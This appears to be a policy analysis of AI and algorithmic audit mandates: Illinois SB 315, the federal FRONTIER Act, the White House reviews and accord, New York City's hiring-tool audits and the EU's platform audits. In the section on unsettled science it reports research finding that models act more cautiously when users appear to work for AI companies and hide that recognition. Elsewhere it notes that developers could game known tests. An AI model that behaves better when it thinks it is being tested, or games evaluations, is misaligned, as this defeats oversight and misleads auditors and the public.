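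The Consumer Technology Association (2026) also complained about the shortage of auditors. It objected that the bill had no clear safe harbor (a provision protecting companies that meet certain conditions from liability) and did not settle who is responsible when someone else modifies a model. The objection about modified models was sound, because the final Act omits a sentence in the May 19 version that excluded a model's original developer from responsibility for versions modified by unaffiliated people. The association also reasonably criticized the rush at the end of the session, as the House voted 16 days after the audit clause first appeared in the bill. Its warning that the law would probably lower Illinois's place in the association's own innovation rankings is less persuasive.

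Some of NetChoice's testimony was about a different bill. Bos criticized a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and asked whether a 0.1 percent chance would count as reasonable. SB 315 contains no such ban. The phrase appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate proposal by Didech, as do the child safety terms that Bos also called too vague. The House did not amend SB 315, so the committee had the same text that became law. Bos wrote to Pritzker a week later to request a veto and omitted the section on vague terms.

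One of Bos's examples did apply to SB 315, which refers to conduct with "no meaningful human oversight" without defining "meaningful". However, the phrase is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what a developer's framework must address. The Act does not require the auditor to certify that anyone's oversight was meaningful.

NetChoice's argument about innovation was weaker. Bos warned of harm to start-ups, which the $500 million threshold excludes, and predicted that developers would leave for other states. Leaving would not help them much, because the registration rule applies to any large developer that deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in Illinois.

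### Whether anyone can do the audits

Jeremy Kudon, who directs an industry group called the American Innovators Network, said that no US company was accredited to audit frontier models, Beecher Local reported. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, replied that small AI evaluation firms and traditional auditing companies could do the work. Both could be right, because a firm can have the skills to audit without being accredited. The Act requires auditors to be competent but doesn't require them to be accredited.

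Latham & Watkins expects the competence and independence rules to shrink the pool of auditors considerably in the short term. Among Wisor's groups, financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit or may be too close to the developers. Bramwell (2026) went further in the accounting trade journal article *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, describing the auditors the statute calls for as a profession that does not exist.

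There seems to be no good count of qualified assessors, and the number needed depends on the job. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit roles it lacks. By that standard, a deep examination of how a company builds its models would require a large, expensive team. The imagined auditors above only had to understand what the biology test was for, read logs, and recognize that further training could make an earlier result out of date.

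The law also covers very few companies. If there were ten, and each paid between $600,000 and $3 million for an audit, together they would spend $6 million to $30 million a year. At $300,000 per employee, including overheads, that would support 20 to 100 people. That is a small market for building a profession, but Illinois could manage with a handful of competent teams.

Still, finding even a handful of auditors by 2028 is not certain, and the Act makes no exception for a developer that looks for one and fails. The attorney general could decline to sue or could seek a small penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but companies would prefer not to rely on that discretion. An exemption for developers that could document a genuine search would have removed most of the unfairness NetChoice complained of, without delaying audits for other developers.

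### The comparison with financial auditing

Supporters often compare AI auditors to accountants. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work much like accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the Illinois law to be a "catalyst" for auditing expertise and standards, and thinks there is enough time before 2028.

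The history of accounting only partly supports this argument. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public, which greatly increased demand for accountants. But the profession already existed, and New York had been licensing public accountants since 1896. Illinois's law requires audits in a field that has no comparable profession.

The history of financial auditing favors the supporters on standards, because mandatory audits did not have to wait for agreed ones. Audits had been compulsory for about 15 years when American accountants formally approved a set of "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase that Illinois borrowed, in 1948. In the meantime, investors relied on some poor audits. In one scandal, the drug company McKesson & Robbins reported nearly $20 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist, and its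 auditors had never gone to look at the inventory.

Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, even though auditing had mature standards. Andersen had earned more from its other work for Enron than from the audit. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and by barring those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Illinois has no such board, and its ban on financial interests clearly covers owning shares but may not cover a consulting contract.

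Financial auditors can also get evidence from outside the company, for example by asking its bank to confirm a balance. An auditor checking whether an AI developer tested a model in April will usually have only the developer's records and employees to rely on, so falsified logs would be harder to detect than an invented bank account.

The lack of standards also creates a danger that the trade associations did not emphasize. If nobody has defined good practice, "generally accepted" practice will be whatever the first few auditors do, and the developers will have selected and paid those auditors. Years of lenient audits could then become the standard for later ones, a form of regulatory capture. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the emergency management agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Even nonbinding guidance would give auditors something to cite when a client wanted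 a less thorough audit.

The CCIA's questions deserve answers, and Illinois could have ordered a study while keeping 2028 as the starting date. NetChoice wanted audits to begin only after a study was complete and the necessary foundations were in place. Those foundations could take a long time to develop if, as the California Assembly committee argued in 2025, demand for auditors has to come first. New York City already requires audits of hiring software, and the European Union requires them of large online platforms. These laws provide better evidence on early mandates than an analogy with accounting does.

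### Auditing without a settled science

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the Illinois audit as modest because a compliance auditor does not have to decide whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards are adequate, questions that experts still dispute. This is a good answer to most of NetChoice's arguments, because checking whether staff ran a promised test before a release requires some technical knowledge but no agreed theory of AI risk.

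Section 10 of the Act also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider those too. If a company announces that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor cannot tell whether that is misleading without interpreting the test results. The Act makes this easier by excusing good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The auditor would probably ask whether the company had decent evidence for what it said.

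The evidence is becoming harder to interpret. According to Krywko, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The researchers changed only the identity presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

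An Illinois auditor could do the job properly and never notice that a model behaved better during a test than it does with customers. If a company promises a certain test in its framework and its staff run it, the company has complied, even if the result is misleading. The slow progress of testing methods therefore does little to hinder the audits, but it limits what the public can learn about safety from a clean report.

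### The reward for vague promises

A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so every specific promise in it creates a legal risk. A company that promises to test the final version of each model could be fined $1 million for failing to do so once, but it could hardly ever be in breach if it promised only to test "where appropriate". The NYU Stern Center found that several developers' published frameworks already include commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

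The Act requires a framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the security of its model weights, and its response to incidents. An auditor could report a company that left one out. But the company decides where each threshold lies. If it set one so high that no model it builds would ever reach it, the auditor would still have to report that the company had complied.

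Didech's separate bill would have handled this better. It required developers to write plans that would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if carried out, which would have given auditors something to check besides the company's own promises. Bos was right that this phrase is hard to apply, and auditors would have needed much more of the science that the field lacks. But the bill also required auditors to list any part of a plan that was too unclear for them to judge compliance. They could do that without a theory of AI risk, and SB 315 could have included the same requirement without the disputed standard.

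## The FRONTIER Act and federal review of AI models

Illinois's audits may never begin, because a bill in Congress would stop states from enforcing their own audit laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would replace state audits with a similar national audit and add a more thorough assessment for the very largest developers. The White House has preferred voluntary measures, including government reviews of new models under rules it has not published. Critics accuse both Congress and the White House of favoring the biggest companies.

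Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a broader draft they released in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The new bill omits the draft's whistleblower protections, which is a loss because auditors often need employees to tell them where to look.

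### Three tiers of developer

The lowest tier has no dollar threshold and includes any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

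A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The audit clause is largely based on Illinois's, but it gives auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents.

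Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years count as "very large" and must also hire a licensed IVO to assess them continuously.

The table shows how these rules apply to three imaginary companies that have each trained a frontier model. The dollar figures are three-year totals.

| | Start-up | Mid-sized laboratory | Technology giant |
|---|---|---|---|
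| Revenue | $39 million | $900 million | $60 billion |
| Spending on AI development | $300 million | $2.5 billion | $45 billion |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obey emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
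| Send regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a compliance auditor every year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an IVO for continuing assessment | No | No | Yes |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $900 million on AI over three years would face an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

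The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but never lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds. But greater efficiency lets developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

### What an IVO would judge

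Like a compliance auditor, an IVO would check whether a company kept its promises. It would also judge whether the company's framework, management and safeguards were good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines them as good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each.

Suppose a company expects $50 billion of benefits from a model, and the IVO puts the chance that it will contribute to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 percent. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes a simple cost-benefit test. Many people would still refuse that bet, especially if they would suffer from the disaster but share little of the benefit. No one knows how to measure the 1 percent, either. NetChoice asked whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe was reasonable, which is a good question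 to ask about this bill.

The IVO would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the company. The company would then have 14 days to describe its response to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. The bill itself does not require the company to follow the recommendations, though it allows regulations that would. Without such regulations, a company could publish a critical report and not act on its recommendations.

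The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found one would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the company to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but it could not normally go to court until the order became final. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

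The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This wording is loose because a model could pose a risk today of a disaster that is years away. A Secretary could apply it to almost any powerful model, or only to models from companies that had annoyed the administration. However, these orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

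### Redactions

Developers could redact published reports on the same grounds as in California and Illinois, and also to protect their methods of preventing risk. A developer that redacted its compliance audit would apparently have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which Illinois does not require. The bill is unclear on this point because its audit clause entitles officials only to a redacted version.

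The rules for IVO reports are clearer. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could see the full reports on request. If a federal or participating state attorney general thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days. Hattingh had criticized state bills for lacking any such procedure. But journalists and researchers could not start a review or obtain the full report through a freedom of information request.

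### The burden on smaller companies

The usual competition objection is that an audit costs a small company proportionally more and so protects its larger rivals. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on a handful of companies and "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

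Franklin is right about audit fees. A company that barely qualified as large could have about $17 million in annual revenue, and a $600,000 audit would cost 3.6 percent of that. But the company would also spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add less than 0.2 percent to that spending.

The maximum fine, however, is the same for every tier, at $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The start-up in the table earns an average of $13 million a year, so a single violation could cost it a year's revenue in 13 days. The technology giant could break the same rule every day for a year and lose less than 2 percent of its revenue. A court might fine the start-up less than the maximum, but a cap that rose with revenue would be fairer and would deter the giant more.

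If banks and hospitals come to prefer models from companies that a licensed IVO has assessed, a start-up exempt from audits will still have to buy an equivalent assessment or lose their business. Tiering cannot prevent this, though this pressure from customers is a much smaller burden than a legal duty to pay for an audit.

NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected instead that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and demands for data could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). His mention of entrepreneurs was a stretch, because the draft's audits applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

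The largest companies have more reason to worry, because an IVO could see unredacted records and interview staff at several rivals, and each company would like to know which of the others' experiments had failed. The FRONTIER Act lets companies impose confidentiality rules on an IVO, but these must be "narrowly tailored". The Act leaves conflicts of interest to future regulations, and its text does not stop an IVO's employee from auditing one company and joining a competitor the next month. The New York bills to restore audits would let the state impose a waiting period, which would be a sensible addition to the Act.

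### Why a large company might want audits

Other critics argue that if the largest companies can easily afford audits, they may support them to get something else. The Washington Examiner reported that when the June draft appeared, the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called it a "giveaway to the AI industry" because it would have blocked state laws.

OpenAI's position gives this argument some support. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with lawmakers in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026) reports that the endorsement referred specifically to IVOs.

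A wish for one national rule explains OpenAI's endorsement of IVOs better than a wish to burden smaller rivals does, because only very large developers would have to hire IVOs. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) described the company's campaign for state laws as a backup plan while federal legislation was stuck. Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until Congress adopts them for the whole country.

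In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) gave more public-spirited reasons, arguing that federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and security, and that requirements should apply to a "handful" of laboratories without entrenching incumbents. He also wrote that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some bills.

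Both kinds of motive could be real, but neither shows whether the bill is good, because a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. It seems more useful to look at what the bill would let a large company control.

The choice of assessor matters most. To get the required license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. But the developer would choose the IVO, and every customer the law created would be an AI company. If six companies qualified as very large, an IVO that offended one of them could lose a sixth of its potential market. Under California's proposed ASSURE Act, by contrast, the state would assign the evaluators.

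Licensing does give an IVO a reason to resist its clients. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a strong incentive, though it might tempt an IVO to protect itself by recommending every precaution it could think of. The threat of a lawsuit would add little pressure, because the bill makes IVOs immune from nearly all suits over a catastrophe.

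The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would also report to Congress each year on the IVO market. The report would cover the number of licensed IVOs, whether they could meet demand, and anything that threatened their independence from the industry. It should show, for instance, whether any IVO did most of its business with one developer. The Comptroller General could only recommend changes, but would not answer to the department that issued the licenses.

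Licensing therefore partly addresses the fear of capture, but it applies only in the top tier. Compliance auditors would not need a license, and the developer would choose and pay them, as in Illinois.

The bill handles the shortage of assessors better than Illinois does, because no company would need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client. But an administration that disliked the law could postpone the assessments indefinitely by licensing no IVOs. According to the Washington Examiner, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that "it's just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

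### One federal rule

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers laws already in force. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the clause targets.

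The June draft would have blocked state regulation of model development in general, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects and has no expiry date. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", and on frontier safety that description fits the new bill even better. She also complained that the draft traded away child safety and consumer protection. That complaint applies less to the new bill, which leaves most such laws to the states.

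Supporters want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. California, New York and Illinois all require a frontier AI framework, and their rules are so far similar enough that a developer could write one document to satisfy all three. The ASSURE Act would make compliance harder, since a company might have to admit California's evaluators while other states required something else. A single standard would also limit how many people can see sensitive information.

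Even so, a permanent ban seems hard to justify for the sake of uniformity. Congress would adopt an audit that Illinois devised and prevent states from improving on it. The bill would also leave a gap, because the ban would take effect immediately while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid both problems, but companies would lose the single national rule that makes the bill attractive to them.

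### Reviews under unpublished rules

In May 2026, while Congress was still debating, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed voluntary agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had postponed signing the longer version after industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs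 AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

Officials finished a framework for the reviews by August 1 and described it to a group of companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that they do not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said it did not clearly define either term. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models.

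Smaller and open-source laboratories told Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Semafor also reported industry concern that some companies that missed the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Companies taking part in the voluntary reviews would hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which their own employees might have limited use of it. The reviews could delay a release more than the FRONTIER Act would, since the bill does not make companies wait for an auditor's approval. Developers of open models avoid that delay. The harm to them is so far a prediction about what customers will want, but they cannot easily prepare for it or argue against the rules if they cannot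 see the rules.

### The case for keeping the rules confidential

The White House gave Semafor no reasons for its secrecy, but there are some good ones. A developer that knew the questions in a test of hacking ability could train its model to do badly on them, and one that knew what score triggered a review could keep its model just below that score. A published test might also show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most. The June order classifies the government's benchmarks for cyber capabilities, which seems right.

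These arguments for secrecy apply to the test questions and perhaps to the passing score. They don't justify hiding how a company can apply, which officials take part, who the "trusted partners" with early access are, or how a developer can dispute a decision. Schools make a similar distinction when they publish a syllabus but keep exam questions secret. Secrecy also does little to prevent companies from gaming the tests to the extent that the government has already briefed those with the most to gain from doing so.

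Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on September 9. It conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but asked for the release of its standards, structure and operational details. It also warned that sharing these only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. The other signers ranged from Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity.

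The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to propose regulations publicly and accept comments from anyone, including laboratories not invited to the White House. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". OpenAI, one of the companies at the briefing, also wanted a civilian body to do the testing. Lehane said in June that the company would press Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

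### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

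The accord is a reasonable outline of how a careful company might organize itself. It mentions that laws might eventually follow, but it has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who is qualified to do assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, limit the assessment to the controls that worked, and truthfully report that an outside evaluator had found no problems.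 Desai also warns that assessments must stay affordable for smaller firms.

The signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If the FRONTIER Act passed, its compliance auditors would have to follow "generally accepted" approaches and best practices, and the ones these six companies had agreed on would be obvious candidates. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting demanding minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill does not similarly require the Under Secretary to write standards for the compliance auditors themselves.

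## Audit laws already in force: hiring tools in New York City and online platforms in the EU

Opponents of Illinois's law predicted that compulsory audits would fail because there were no qualified auditors or standards. Two older laws provide evidence on this. New York City has required employers to audit some of the software they use to select job applicants since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to publish yearly audits since 2024. Both places quickly had auditors but not good standards, and few of the New York employers that researchers checked had published an audit.

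### New York's bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law also covers promotions and applies to employers of any size.

Coverage depends on how the employer uses the software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. Suppose two companies license the same program for scoring résumés. One counts the score for half of its decision and the interview and references for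 a quarter each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 40 percent each, so it doesn't need one, and an applicant to both companies would have no way of knowing about the difference.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

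Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination suit under other laws.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Few employers choose applicants by that cutoff. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.92, which is close to parity. An employer that interviews only the top 20 applicants might interview 14 men and 6 women, a ratio of 0.43 that the audit would not show.

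### Missing reports

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 Cornell students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In the autumn of 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

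The students found no audit report for about 95 percent of these employers, but the study does not show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the rules don't cover. It might still have been looking for an auditor, or have posted its report somewhere the students did not look. It might also have paid for an audit, disliked the results and kept them to itself. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

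Some employers probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

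Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination suit could cost much more, and a published audit would give the plaintiff evidence. A lawyer might well advise an employer with poor audit results to withhold them and risk the fine.

### The quality of the published audits

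Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That share is much higher than the earlier study's nine in 386, but much of the gap probably comes from counting audits instead of individual ratios. The reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 percent. Still, quite a few employers do publish unflattering numbers.

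The numbers are often unreliable, mainly because applicants don't have to state their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have advanced 40 women out of 150, and the women's impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2.

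Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published results and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. They may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data, and at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

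Auditors applied New York's formula in different ways, even though it is a more exact standard than any Illinois has set. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so a correctly calculated impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called its system "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking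 the law.

The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department could have consulted the city's technology office but didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. However, it had chosen the 32 companies it reviewed from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had posted audits, so the review could not show how many other companies should have posted one.

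Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded the department had this power but rarely used it. Their firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings broadly agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, citing limited resources. That reason is weaker now. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions.

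### Europe's platform audits

The EU avoided New York's worst mistake by deciding for itself which companies its law covers. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37 of the DSA, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" when judging compliance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that this standard applies to all of the platform's obligations under the Act.

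The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The report must also describe the audit's methods and include a declaration of interests, according to Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then publishes the report with its response, in which it must justify rejecting any recommendation.

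Nineteen services published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations. Large accounting firms did much of the work. For example, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that the overall result was negative for 18 of the 19. Failing one obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so this result sounds worse than it was. KPMG (2026) reports that 72 percent of first-year opinions were positive, 17 percent were positive with comments and 11 percent were negative. These figures must refer to individual obligations, and at that rate a platform with 100 obligations would have failed 11.

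In the second year, 79 percent of the auditors' opinions were positive and 6 percent were negative. KPMG found that content moderation drew the most negative opinions that year. The platforms may have improved, or they may have learned what auditors like to see. The percentages alone don't show which, and KPMG has an interest in the audits looking useful.

### Duties without a benchmark

Many of the DSA's obligations are vague. For instance, a platform must deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner, but the law does not specify a number of hours or days. Under the Commission's audit rules, as reproduced by Eurlexa, the platform supplies the benchmarks that the auditor uses. An auditor who has reservations about a benchmark can state them and still give an opinion of "positive with comments".

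Suppose one platform defines "timely" as within seven days and usually takes six. Its auditor might note that seven days seems slow but conclude that the platform complied. A second platform that promises an answer within 24 hours and often takes 30 might get a negative opinion, although its users wait much less. The first platform's auditor could reject the seven-day benchmark, but would have to defend that decision to the client without a legal number to cite.

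X's *2025 BDO audit implementation report* (2025) covers a duty to engage in good faith with outside bodies that settle disputes with users. The auditor acknowledged that X had a process for this but saw no case in which X had needed it, and gave a positive opinion with comments. That opinion fairly describes X's paperwork but is little evidence of whether X would act in good faith.

KPMG reports that Commission investigations also limited what auditors could conclude. The audits were therefore probably least informative on some of the questions that most worried the Commission.

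Outside researchers have mostly been critical. Zornetta (2026) studied the reports on all 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' disclosures. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four of the reports and found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and lacked technical depth in evaluating AI systems. Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, called the first documents "often unwieldy". DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) did find some of the disclosures useful, including those of the platforms' own benchmarks, because outsiders can criticize a benchmark they can see.

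The Commission does not seem to have published an overall assessment of the reports' quality. Its rules, reproduced by Lexaris, describe the audits as an important tool that can inform its supervision. It has continued its own investigations, which suggests that it does not regard a positive audit opinion as conclusive.

### False assurance

These results support the objection that a weak audit may be worse than none, which is a better argument against audit mandates than the shortage of auditors. An employer that buys an unaudited hiring tool knows that nobody independent has checked it, and might test it or monitor the results. If the vendor provides an audit, the employer may not bother.

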